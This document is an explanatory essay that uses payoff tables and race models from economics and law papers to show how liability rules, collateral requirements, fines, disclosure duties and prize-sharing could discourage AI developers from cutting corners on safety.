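# Liability rules and mandatory disclosure as remedies for races between AI developers

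## Why a developer may gain by cutting corners, and what law can change

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) compete to release more capable systems before their rivals do, and safety work slows them down. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour takes staff and computing power, and delaying a release to fix a fault may lose customers to a competitor. If one company saves time by doing less safety work, the others have a reason to do less too, and all of them can end up running risks that none would have chosen for itself. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better if all cooperated, but each expects to gain by not cooperating.

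Liability rules require a company to pay for harm it causes. Mandatory disclosure requires it to publish, or report to an authority, facts about its models, safety practices or incidents. When these rules work, they do so by changing what a company gains from cutting corners, not by forbidding it to race. Cutting corners here means developing or releasing a system with less safety work than the developer would choose if its rivals were equally careful.

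### A game between two developers

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can describe the problem compactly. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) shows the AI race as a table with letters for the payoffs. The table below uses invented numbers instead. They are one firm's payoffs in billions of dollars, and its rival's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

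| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm is careful** | 6 | 0 |
| **Firm cuts corners** | 8 | 3 |

The numbers represent two firms competing for the same customers. If only one cuts corners, it reaches the market first and takes most of the customers, while the careful firm earns nothing. If both are careful, they share the market. If both cut corners, they also share it, but failures and lost reputation halve their earnings.

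By cutting corners, a firm gains 2 if its rival is careful (8 instead of 6) and 3 if its rival is careless (3 instead of 0). Cutting corners is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it leaves a firm better off whatever its rival does. Both firms cut corners and get 3 each, although they would get 6 each if both were careful. Promising to be careful does not help much, since each firm would gain by breaking its promise. Game theorists call this pattern the prisoner's dilemma.

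Some evidence suggests that real developers see their position this way. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, told an interviewer that his company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder to bear. In September 2026 he called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) takes this appeal as the starting point for a formal model. Executives have other reasons to say such things in public, so this is weak evidence, but it is consistent with a firm that would like the payoff of 6 and fears the payoff of 0.

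The table could also be too pessimistic about the industry, for reasons Askell and colleagues acknowledge. The 8 depends on an advantage from being first, but firms that arrive later can sometimes copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait for regulators to decide. If those benefits brought the 8 below 6, a firm facing a careful rival would have no reason to cut corners, even without any law. The table also assumes that firms care only about profit, which Askell and colleagues call a worst case and do not find plausible. Finally, it describes a single encounter, whereas companies that meet repeatedly can build trust or retaliate, and either makes cooperation easier.

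### What liability takes away

Let L be expected liability, the extra amount a developer should expect to pay if it cuts corners. Liability lowers both payoffs in the bottom row by L, to 8 − L and 3 − L.

Once L exceeds 2, cutting corners is no longer the better choice against a careful rival, because 8 − L is less than 6. It remains the better choice against a careless rival until L reaches 3. Between 2 and 3, the firms are therefore in a coordination game, in which each does best by doing what it expects the other to do, and both the careful and the careless outcome can persist. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants were more likely to keep choosing the unsafe option after both sides had chosen it, which suggests how a careless outcome could persist. Above 3, care has the higher payoff whatever the rival does, so it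 becomes the dominant strategy.

How big is L? It is the product of three quantities:

L = added chance of harm × damages the firm can pay × chance of having to pay

Suppose that cutting corners adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident that does $500 billion of harm, and that after such an accident the firm has a 50% chance of having to pay. Then L is 0.01 × 500 × 0.5, or $2.5 billion. That is enough to end the dominance of cutting corners and not enough to make care dominant. (Multiplying a payment by its probability assumes that the firm is neutral about risk. Steven Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002), a standard treatment of the subject, starts from the same assumption: a 10% chance of owing $100,000 counts as a sure cost of $10,000.)

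Cutting corners costs the public an expected $5 billion (one percentage point of $500 billion), while the firm gains only $2 billion or $3 billion. If the firm always had to pay in full, L would be 5 and the firm would do clearly better by taking care. Cutting corners is profitable in this example only because the firm can expect to avoid paying for some of the harm.

A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of someone with assets of $30,000, who will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability. If the developer can pay no more than $200 billion, L falls to 0.01 × 200 × 0.5, or 1, and cutting corners is again the better choice whatever its rival does. Better courts would not fix this, because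 L would be only 2 even if the developer were certain to lose every lawsuit. It would then have nothing to gain or lose by cutting corners when its rival is careful, and would still gain by doing so when its rival is not. Only a rule that puts more money at stake, such as compulsory insurance or a minimum level of assets, can change that.

Shavell (2002) extends the point even to large corporations if their activities could cause mass injuries, and observes that the incentive is weakest for precautions that matter only in an extreme accident. A developer that can pay at most $200 billion in damages has good reason to prevent a $1 billion failure, but much less reason to pay for a safeguard whose only use is to keep a $200 billion disaster from becoming a $500 billion one.

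### Negligence and strict liability

L also depends on which rule the courts apply. Under negligence, a firm is liable only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it is liable for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care.

Negligence is the ordinary rule in American law. According to a Lawfare article, a company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract, so frontier developers are already exposed to considerable liability if their carelessness causes injury or property damage. Courts apply strict liability to only a few activities, such as blasting and keeping wild animals. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues that frontier AI should be among them because its consequences can also be abnormally dangerous.

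Shavell compares strict liability and negligence using an example in which an accident would cost 100. The probability of an accident is 15% with no care, 10% with moderate care, which costs 3, and 8% with high care, which costs 6. Adding the cost of care to the expected harm gives totals of 15, 13 and 14, so moderate care is best for society. A strictly liable firm bears these totals itself, so it chooses moderate care. Under negligence, a firm that meets the legal standard owes nothing. If the standard is moderate care, the firm's expected costs are 15, 3 and 6, so it also chooses moderate care.

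Both rules lead to the same choice here, but negligence gives the firm a much stronger incentive to make it. Moving from no care to moderate care saves the firm 12 under negligence and only 2 under strict liability. The difference matters when the firm's assets are limited. If the firm has assets of only 50, its costs under strict liability are 7.5, 8 and 10, so it takes no care. Under negligence they are 7.5, 3 and 6, so it still takes moderate care. Shavell's 1986 paper proves that the judgment-proof problem is, in general, milder under negligence. The formula for L above counts only the added chance of harm, which fits strict liability. Under a negligence rule that works as in this example, the careless firm would pay for the whole risk, and L would be larger.

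To apply negligence, a court has to know what the firm did and what a reasonable firm would have done. Shavell thinks this is especially hard for research and design decisions, where a court may never learn that a firm had a chance to reduce a risk. Negligence also gives a careful firm no reason to consider the remaining harm when it decides how much of a risky activity to undertake, which is a serious defect if the activity is dangerous even when done carefully. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* finds current American law too weak because it requires proof of negligence and narrowly limits punitive damages, which are damages above the victim's loss. The need for proof makes a developer less likely to have to pay, and the limits on punitive damages keep a court from making up for that with a larger award.

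Other scholars prefer to build on existing law. In the 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence law with some qualifications, arguing that it is flexible enough for systems with a vast range of uses and takes better account of AI's benefits to people other than the developer. But Ramakrishnan would let a victim's case reach a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model behaves in a way closely analogous to a crime.

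### What disclosure adds

When L is between 2 and 3, each firm's better choice depends on the probability p it assigns to its rival being careful. The expected payoff is 6p from being careful and 8p + 3(1 − p) − L, or 5p + 3 − L, from cutting corners. Being careful is therefore better when p is greater than 3 − L. That threshold is 50% when L is 2.5, 90% when L is 2.1, and 10% when L is 2.9.

Disclosure directly affects p. If each firm must publish which tests it ran before a release, a careful firm can show that it is careful, and its rival can safely be careful too. But the same reports can reveal that a rival is cutting corners, and then the sensible response is to cut corners as well. Outside the band between 2 and 3, this knowledge makes no difference, because each firm has the same best choice whatever it learns.

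Disclosure also supplies evidence, such as test results and incident reports, that can help a victim prove who caused the harm and whether the developer took reasonable care. If this evidence raises the developer's chance of having to pay from 50% to 80%, L becomes 0.01 × 500 × 0.8, or 4, and taking care becomes the dominant strategy. With the $200 billion limit, the same evidence raises L only from 1 to 1.6.

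| Chance of having to pay | Damages the firm can pay | L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500 billion | 2.5 | Coordination game |
| 50% | $200 billion | 1.0 | Cutting corners is dominant |
| 80% | $500 billion | 4.0 | Care is dominant |
| 80% | $200 billion | 1.6 | Cutting corners is dominant |

Developers may not volunteer this evidence. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of lawsuits discourages them from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, and considers this especially disturbing because society relies on developers to find those risks. Shavell noticed the same problem in product design generally, because a firm that starts to investigate a danger may create a record that later shows it could have done more. Liability alone can therefore reduce the evidence it depends on. This is a strong argument for mandatory disclosure, but the duty would have to cover testing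 as well as publication, since a developer required only to publish existing results could avoid producing any.

A fine for cutting corners lowers the figures in the bottom row of the table, as damages do, by the amount of the fine times the chance of detection. A $5 billion fine with an even chance of detection takes off $2.5 billion, the same as the liability in the first example. Unlike damages, a fine can be imposed before an accident happens. Damages have to be enormous to deter because the added chance of harm is only 1%, while a fine for skipping a test can be a hundredth of the size, which a firm worth $200 billion can pay. But someone has to recognise a cut corner before anything has gone wrong, and Shavell points out that a regulator's rules can only be as good as its knowledge. If the fine is due only after an accident, it is limited by what the firm can pay, just as damages are.

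Disclosure duties need their own penalties. In the example without the $200 billion limit, handing over the evidence costs a careless firm $1.5 billion, the difference between an L of 4 and an L of 2.5. The firm will hide the evidence unless it expects to lose more than that by doing so.

### Why the usual restraints may be weaker for AI

Many industries reward speed, but most of them do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues, all at OpenAI when they wrote, give pharmaceuticals as an example. They argue that the most plausible explanation is that customers, courts and regulators together make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. They expect all three restraints to be weaker for AI.

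Customers can punish a company only for dangers they can see, and outsiders can hardly judge the safety of a complex machine learning model. Waiting until failures expose these dangers is a poor option when a failure could be irreversible. Courts have trouble with harms spread over many people, such as a loss of trust in online sources, because such harms are hard to trace to any one company. The largest harms may also exceed what a company or its insurer can pay. Regulators need to understand the technology in detail, but even its developers understand it only partly. Companies can also respond to regulation by moving to another country.

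Askell and colleagues add that if AI progress came in sudden leaps, the first company to make one might gain so much that neither customers nor courts could restrain it. If the prize for cutting corners alone in the invented table rose from 8 to 20, L would have to exceed 14 to deter a firm whose rival is careful. The expected harm to the public would still be only 5, so even perfect liability would not deter the firm, and some control before release would be needed.

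These arguments rest on the nature of the technology, and the paper does not measure how strongly each restraint acts on AI firms compared with, say, drug makers. It also dates from 2019, when there was very little law aimed at AI. In 2026, Ramakrishnan reported that legislatures had begun to pass AI liability statutes and that courts were hearing the first major batch of lawsuits over general-purpose models, but still called advance regulation of the models' development "anemic". On this account, most governance of AI for now comes from tort law (the law of civil wrongs), chiefly negligence.

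### Whether customers already reward safety

A company that wants business clients has reason to build a reputation for reliable products, and Anthropic has made this part of its strategy. A Fortune profile discussed the idea under the heading "Safety leads to sales". TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reported Amodei's hope that the company's way of competing could start a "race to the top". If this is right, the payoff table understates what careful firms earn, and there may be less need for legal remedies.

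Economic theory gives the objection some support. In another of Shavell's examples, a product costs 10 to make, and the maker can spend 2 more to cut the buyer's expected accident losses from 9 to 3. Buyers who know this add the expected losses to the price, which gives 19 for the careless product and 15 for the careful one, so the careless maker loses its customers even without liability. If buyers cannot tell which maker is careful, they compare only the prices of 10 and 12. The careful maker then loses, and liability is needed to give makers a reason to take care. Shavell expects commercial buyers to be fairly well informed because they buy often and in quantity, which suggests that Anthropic's strategy has its best chance with the commercial clients it seeks.

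A developer may invest too little in safety even when its business clients are well informed. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to competing firms, such as travel agencies that run chatbots. The agencies bear the cost when a chatbot gives a customer bad advice, so they will pay the provider more for a safer model. But they bargain over the fee and keep part of the benefit, so the provider may invest less in safety than would be best for the industry's profits or for the market as a whole. In this model, a legal minimum level of safety raises investment, though a strict one cuts profits and could drive the provider out of the market. The main model has only one provider, so it contains no race between developers. Tsoy also deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks.

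Customers and courts can also reinforce each other. Suppose clients pay a careful developer an extra $1 billion whatever its rival does. The top row of the table becomes 7 and 1, and the thresholds for L drop from 2 and 3 to 1 and 2. An L of 1.6, which was too weak before, now produces a coordination game, and an L of 2.5 makes care the dominant strategy.

Clients, however, will pay only for protection against their own losses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. One example is intimate images made of people without their consent, where the victim bears the harm but never bought anything. Shavell treats victims who are strangers to the firm separately because they have no purchase to withhold. Most of the people harmed by a $500 billion accident would be strangers in this sense.

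## A race model in which private liability delays unsafe deployment

In the payoff table above, an accident hurts a firm only through lost business and court judgments. A large enough catastrophe would also hurt the developer directly, along with everyone else. Tan (2025) argues in *The Suicide Region* that fear of such a catastrophe would not slow the race without help from the law.

Tan, a finance researcher, models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to perform every cognitive task that humans can. The paper is mainly about the United States and China, but the same algebra applies to two companies. Liability is easier to enforce against companies, because a court can make a company pay, while no authority can reliably make a superpower do so.

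### Why a shared catastrophe does not deter

The player that deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. Let V be the value of a working AGI, I the cost of deploying it, π the probability that it is safe, D the loss that a catastrophe would inflict on each player, and S the follower's share of the prize. The expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

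The term (1 − π)D, the expected loss from catastrophe, appears in both lines. The follower bears it without having deployed anything.

In an illustrative example (the numbers are not Tan's), there is no prize for second place (S = 0), deployment costs 10, the system is safe with probability 0.9, and a catastrophe would cost each player 100. If the prize for first place is 15, the leader expects 13.5 − 10 − 10 = −6.5 and the follower expects −10, so a player that expects its rival to deploy would rather go first. If a catastrophe would instead cost each player 200, the payoffs fall to −16.5 and −20, but going first is still better by 3.5. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

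Tan points out that a nuclear standoff works differently. A country that refrains from a first strike avoids the war, so a more destructive war makes striking first less attractive. But holding back from deploying AGI does not protect a player from the harm if its rival deploys anyway.

### Three values at which deployment makes sense

Each threshold below is the value of V above which deployment passes a particular test.

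| Threshold | Test | Calculation | Value of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | Leading pays more than following | I / π = 10 / 0.9 | 11.1 |
| Break-even | The leader's own payoff is positive | [I + (1 − π)D] / π = 20 / 0.9 | 22.2 |
| Social | The two payoffs add up to more than zero | [I + 2(1 − π)D] / π = 30 / 0.9 | 33.3 |

Only the racing threshold does not depend on D, because the catastrophe term cancels when the two payoffs are compared. The social threshold counts D twice because both players suffer the catastrophe. Tan calls the range from 11.1 to 22.2 the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. A worse catastrophe widens this range. If D is 200, the break-even threshold rises to 33.3 while the racing threshold stays at 11.1.

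A higher racing threshold means later deployment if the prize grows as the technology improves. Delay also gives safety research more time, and Tan assumes that this research raises π towards 1 at a diminishing rate. If waiting raised π from 0.9 to 0.95, the social threshold would drop from 33.3 to 21.1. But Tan compares payoffs only at the moment of deployment and leaves the best timing to later work, so the model gives no estimate of how many months a liability rule would delay deployment.

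The racing threshold also assumes that somebody will deploy. With a prize of 15, a player that waits loses 10 only if its rival deploys. If both wait, both get 0, which is better than the −6.5 from deploying. Two players that trusted each other would therefore wait, so in this range the model looks more like the coordination game of the previous section than the prisoner's dilemma. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could make each side less afraid of its rival while neither is close to deploying.

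If the prize is between 22.2 and 33.3, the leader would deploy even if it trusted the follower to wait forever. With a prize of 30, the leader expects to gain 7 by deploying and the follower expects to lose 10, so together they are worse off by 3. This is an ordinary case of harm to others, which liability exists to correct.

Tan adds that a player may think itself safer than its rival, and cites public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples. Suppose a player puts its own chance of safe deployment at 0.9 and its rival's at 0.8. The expected catastrophe loss from letting the rival lead is now 20 instead of 10. That difference cancels the whole cost of deployment, and the racing threshold falls to zero. If each player thinks itself safer, at least one is wrong, and both race harder because they fear a catastrophe.

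For the same reason, Tan doubts that a "warning shot", a serious accident short of global ruin, would slow the race. It might convince both players that D is larger, but a larger D does not change the racing threshold, or lowers it if each player believes itself the safer one. The accident might also make the players less confident in their systems, but in this example a fall in π from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the threshold only to 12.5. On Tan's account, a warning shot matters if it leads governments to change the payoffs.

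### A charge that falls on the leader alone

One such change is a private liability C that the leader owes if its system proves unsafe. The leader's expected payoff falls by (1 − π)C and the follower's stays the same, so nothing cancels. The racing threshold becomes:

[I + (1 − π)C] / π

A charge of 100 raises it from 11.1 to 22.2, which eliminates the range in which players race at an expected loss. A charge of 200 raises it to 33.3, the social threshold. Tan calls this result the "double liability rule", under which the leader should owe twice each player's loss from the catastrophe.

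The right charge is 200, even though the leader harms only one other player, and harms it by 100. A charge of 100 would be enough if the players trusted each other to wait, because it raises the break-even threshold to 33.3. But a player that expects its rival to deploy expects to suffer the catastrophe whether it leads or follows. Its own loss of 100 therefore no longer deters it, so the charge has to replace that loss as well as cover the rival's.

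Tan assumes that the charge does not go to the follower, whereas ordinary damages go to the victim. If the leader had to pay the follower 100 after a catastrophe, the follower's expected loss would fall from 10 to 0 and the leader's would rise by 10. Following would become more attractive and leading less so, and the racing threshold would reach 33.3 with a payment of only 100. Full compensation therefore has the same effect as the double charge, provided that the follower survives to collect it and the leader can pay.

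Neither condition is safe to assume after a global catastrophe. Tan therefore wants the leader to hand over the money before it deploys, either to an independent custodian in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond, which holds the money in a separate legal entity. This is an answer to the judgment-proof problem. (Several older industries have compulsory insurance or collateral schemes of this general kind.)

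### When the leader forfeits the money

The paper describes the collateral inconsistently. In the text, a leader that deploys without an independent safety certificate forfeits it whether or not anything goes wrong, but in the equation the leader forfeits it only if the system proves unsafe, which has probability 1 − π.

If forfeiture is certain, the full charge counts against the leader's payoff, and the racing threshold is (I + C) / π. A charge of 20 then gives a threshold of 30 / 0.9, or 33.3. A payment due only one time in ten has to be ten times as large to have the same effect, as in the earlier comparison of fines and damages.

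This makes the scheme in Tan's text more practical than the rule Tan derives. Tan concedes that no company or state could post collateral equal to twice the cost of global ruin, and recommends the rule mainly for disasters that are severe but survivable. Tan also notes that a smaller charge still helps. Under the equation, for example, a charge of 50 raises the racing threshold to 16.7. If forfeiture is certain, the necessary sum is 2(1 − π)D, which shrinks as the risk shrinks.

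However, a regulator must know the risk to set the smaller sum. If the true chance of catastrophe is 30% rather than 10%, the social threshold is 100. A charge of 200 that depends on the outcome still produces this threshold, because the leader itself multiplies the charge by the higher risk. A charge of 20 that applies whatever the outcome produces a threshold of only 42.9. Certification could make up for this if the certifier understood systems well enough to refuse dangerous ones, but then most of the protection would come from the certificate, and the collateral would serve to enforce it. Tan acknowledges that the scheme cannot operate without safety certification that outsiders can audit.

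### People outside the race

The social threshold of 33.3 counts only the payoffs of the two racers. A catastrophe that ruined both would presumably harm many other people. If the harm to them were another 1,000, the total harm would be 1,200 and the social threshold would be (10 + 120) / 0.9, or 144.4. The matching charge would be 1,200. The doubling arises because the model contains only two people. The general rule is that the leader should face the whole harm to everyone, including itself.

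The model also omits benefits to outsiders. If a safe AGI would cure diseases or lower prices for people who own no part of it, deployment could be worthwhile at a lower V than the formula implies. The paper gives no way to tell which omission is larger, so 33.3 and the double charge are best read as showing only the direction of liability's effect.

### Sharing the prize

Tan worries that even a heavy charge may fail if the winner takes everything, since a leader might forfeit its collateral in return for lasting dominance over its rival. In the model, this is not always a problem. A prize of 500 exceeds the racing threshold under any of the charges above, but it also exceeds the social threshold.

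It becomes a problem when part of the prize is taken from the follower. Suppose V is 40, of which 30 is wealth or power the follower loses. The leader still gains 40 if all goes well, and it deploys despite a charge of 200 because 40 is more than 33.3. Society gains only 10 if all goes well, so deployment is worth 9 − 20 − 10, or −21, to society. Tan's planner does not account for this because it counts all of V as new value.

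The proposed remedy is to raise S, the follower's share. Without a charge, the racing threshold is I / [(1 − 2S)π], which rises with S and becomes infinite at one half, where leading brings no advantage over following. With the numbers used here, a share of one third gives 10 / 0.3, or 33.3, the same threshold as a charge of 200. Combining a charge of 100 with a share of one sixth also gives this threshold.

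Tan's example of how this might work in practice is the "windfall clause", a 2020 proposal for distributing the extraordinary profits of advanced AI. How much the leader must give up depends on who receives the money. Giving a third of the prize to the rival is enough to reach the threshold, because it makes winning less valuable and losing less painful. If the money went to the general public, the leader would have to give up two thirds.

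Prize-sharing avoids one weakness of liability because the leader owes the money when it has succeeded and can pay. But it has a serious enforcement problem. Tan's premise is that the winner of an AGI race would dominate its rival in every domain, and a winner that powerful might keep the prize. A promise to share would then not reassure the loser beforehand. Prize-sharing is more plausible for companies that remain subject to a court than for rival states.

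*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) builds on Tan's model and proposes a voluntary scheme in place of liability or windfall clauses. Participants would finance it from the surplus that the race generates, and the money would speed up safety learning. Faster learning lowers the break-even threshold, so the scheme would narrow the range of loss-making deployment by lowering its upper end, whereas liability raises its lower end. The obvious difficulty is that the scheme depends on the racers choosing to join.

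### How much of the race liability could remove

Tan's algebra does not show whether harm to others or the contest for the prize contributes more to a race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the two in a model of three competing labs. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A lab that devotes more finishes sooner and is more likely to win a commercial prize, but leaves less time for safety knowledge to accumulate. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

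The race runs from the automation of machine learning engineering to the arrival of AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. In Gan's baseline, racing labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 6%.

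To divide up the difference, Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard, a running total of risk, before a lab will accept the delay. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough, but a racing lab requires 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 comes from ordinary impatience, 0.5 from the lab's disregard for harm to the other labs, and 7.5 from the contest.

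Although the contest accounts for about 94% of the excess on this measure, liability can still have a large effect, because the contest and incomplete liability multiply each other's effects. A lab that bears only a third of the harm it causes gives three times too much weight to every private gain from speed, including its gain from the contest. If it had to count all the harm, it would accept a month of delay for a reduction of 2.75 points instead of requiring 8.3, and capability research would fall from 50% to 3.1% of computing power.

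Gan does not model a liability rule, but one that made each lab pay in full for the damage to the others would have this effect. The table gives the resulting risk of catastrophe, along with a second case in which Gan starts from a 25% risk. (The two approximate figures follow from the percentages Gan reports.)

| | Baseline | Lower-risk case |
|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 75% | 25% |
| Labs race but count all the harm to one another | 33% | about 8% |
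| Labs ignore harm to one another but have no contest | 12% | about 10% |
| Common rule | 6% | 4% |

Pricing only the harm to others would close about 61% of the gap between racing and the common rule in the baseline, and about 80% in the lower-risk case. Removing only the contest would close 91% and 69%, respectively. The two figures for each case add up to more than 100% because either change also weakens the other cause. Averaging over the two orders in which the causes can be removed, Gan attributes 65% of the baseline gap to the contest and 35% to harm to others. In the lower-risk case, the contest's share falls to 44%, making harm to others the larger cause.

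These results come from an illustrative scenario. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan had no data on how strongly the prize rewards speed. Gan assumed that labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that split. That choice largely determines the 94%. The lower-risk case shows how much changing one input can change the result.

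The effect of liability might also be larger or smaller than the table shows. The model includes only the labs' own losses, so a rule that charged them for harm to the public would slow them further. But a catastrophe in the model leaves every lab worthless and unable to pay damages, so the estimates for liability apply only to money collected in advance.

Requiring more safety work does not remove the incentive to race either. When Gan makes every lab devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the risk falls from 75% to 53.6%. The labs respond to the added protection by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, which keeps the risk from falling further.

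### A weak safety rule that lowers safety

A badly placed safety requirement can reduce safety. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a downstream firm that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The developer sets an initial level of safety, which the downstream firm can then raise. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms share the revenue.

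In the paper's numerical example, revenue equals the product's final level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With no regulation and an even split of revenue, each firm adds 0.25, so the final level is 0.50. Each firm receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, which leaves a profit of 0.1875.

Now a regulator requires the downstream firm, and only that firm, to deliver safety of at least 0.49. Although the product already exceeds this minimum, the rule makes it profitable for the developer to contribute no safety. If revenue is still split evenly and the developer adds nothing, the downstream firm will raise safety from 0 to 0.49 alone, because it still makes a profit of 0.0049. The developer loses 0.005 in revenue but saves its entire cost of 0.0625. Final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

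The firms can lessen this effect by bargaining over the split in advance. Laufer and colleagues work out a version in which the firms choose the split that gives the highest combined profit, and the developer's share rises to about 88%. The developer and the downstream firm then each add 0.245 to safety, for a total of 0.49 again. The developer's profit nearly doubles, to 0.37, while the downstream firm's falls to zero.

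A weaker rule can reduce safety by more than 0.01. If the revenue split stays even, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 makes it worthwhile for the developer to stop investing, which leaves the product at the floor. A floor of 0.38 would reduce safety by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer would lose too much revenue by stopping, and a floor above 0.50 cannot reduce safety below its original level. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, for any revenue split that gives both firms a share, some weak floor reduces safety.

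This model has no competing developers, and its rule is a minimum standard, not liability. The same danger could still arise under a law that made only the downstream firm pay for accidents. If the prospect of damages forced that firm to make up for whatever safety the developer left out, the developer could save money by leaving out more. Whether it did would depend on how much customers paid for safety and whether the downstream firm could refuse the deal or demand a better contract.

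Placing duties on both firms reverses the result. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the downstream firm must reach 1, safety doubles from 0.5 to 1 and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. The firms could not have achieved this by agreement, because once the developer had added its 0.5, the downstream firm would do best to stop at 0.75. It would then earn 0.3125 and the developer would earn 0.125. A developer that foresaw this would not invest 0.5, so both firms have reason to want a binding rule.

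## Race models and an experiment on what rivals know about each other

In the payoff table, disclosure helped when it showed each firm whether its rival was careful. Reports on safety practice can provide that information, while reports on capabilities show who is ahead and by how much. A law can require either kind of report, and the two can have opposite effects.

### When knowing the gap makes a race more dangerous

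In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, an early formal model of an AI race. They concluded, to their surprise, that the danger increases as teams know more about one another's capabilities.

Each team in the model has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its system turns out safe. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, describes it as a one-off game with three versions, in which the teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's.

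Suppose two teams have capabilities that are random numbers between 0 and 1, and each team regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.5. Each wins half the time and half of its wins are safe, so its expected payoff is 0.25, counting a safe win as 1. If one team cut its safety to 0.4, its chance of winning would rise to 59.5%, but its payoff would fall to 0.238 because a larger share of its wins would end in disaster. Raising safety to 0.6 would also lower its payoff, to 0.243. Both teams therefore stay at 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%.

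Now let both teams see both capabilities. The trailing team knows that it will lose unless it cuts safety, and losing is worth nothing to it, so it will cut as far as it must. The leader can then afford no more safety than the size of its lead. With capabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the lead is 0.1 and the risk of disaster is 90%. With 0.9 and 0.2, the risk is only 30%. The average lead between two random numbers of this kind is one third, so the average risk is 67%, compared with 50% when the teams knew nothing. (With five teams the figures are 83% and 80%.)

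Information increases the danger here because a team that knows it is behind has nothing to lose by cutting safety and can catch up by doing so. A team that does not know its position might already be ahead, so it has a possible win to protect. Hostility between the teams adds to the danger but does not fully explain why information is harmful. If each team valued a rival's safe success at half the value of its own, the leader could choose a safety level of twice its lead, and the average risk would fall to 42%. But uninformed teams would then choose full safety, so information would still increase the danger.

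Each team also chooses only once, so it cannot see that a rival has been careful and respond with care. The model therefore leaves out the main benefit of disclosing safety practice. It is a good argument against publishing a league table of capabilities, but it is little help in deciding whether to publish test results.

### A race in which firms can slow down

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that can watch each other and respond. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from zero (a pause) to one (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a steady rate, slower than full speed, that neither firm controls.

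There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a risk of disaster, which can grow as the more capable firm moves further past the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A pause does not remove this risk immediately, because systems that are already too advanced remain dangerous until safety research catches up.

A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. In the following example (the numbers are not from the paper), a year of racing raises a firm's own profit by 40% and cuts its rival's by 20%. The threshold rises at half of full speed, the firms discount future profits at 30%, and the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold. The percentages are continuous annual rates.

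If both firms race, their profits grow at 20% a year. If both "pace", advancing together along the threshold, profits grow at 10% a year and there is no risk. The table gives the value of each course, in years of current profit, to a firm that starts level with its rival at the threshold.

| Annual risk above the threshold | Both race | Both pace | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 | 5 | Only racing |
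| 15% | 4 | 5 | Racing or pacing |
| 25% | 2.9 | 5 | Only pacing |

The boundaries between these regions are at 10% and 20%. Below 10%, the extra growth from racing is worth more than the risk. A firm can get at least the racing value by racing, whatever its rival does, so neither firm would keep a promise to pace forever.

The upper boundary comes from asking whether a firm should slow down when its rival never will. Slowing from full speed to the speed of the threshold costs the firm 20 points of growth, half of the 40% it gains from a year of racing. This is worthwhile only if it avoids a risk greater than 20%, and only a firm with a lead can avoid the risk in this way, because the risk depends on the most capable system in existence. Above 20%, then, a leader gains by slowing down until its rival catches up, even if the rival will go on racing. This is why racing by both firms at all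 times cannot be an equilibrium, a situation in which neither firm gains by changing its own plan. (The three regions apply to strategies that depend only on the current positions of the firms and the threshold.)

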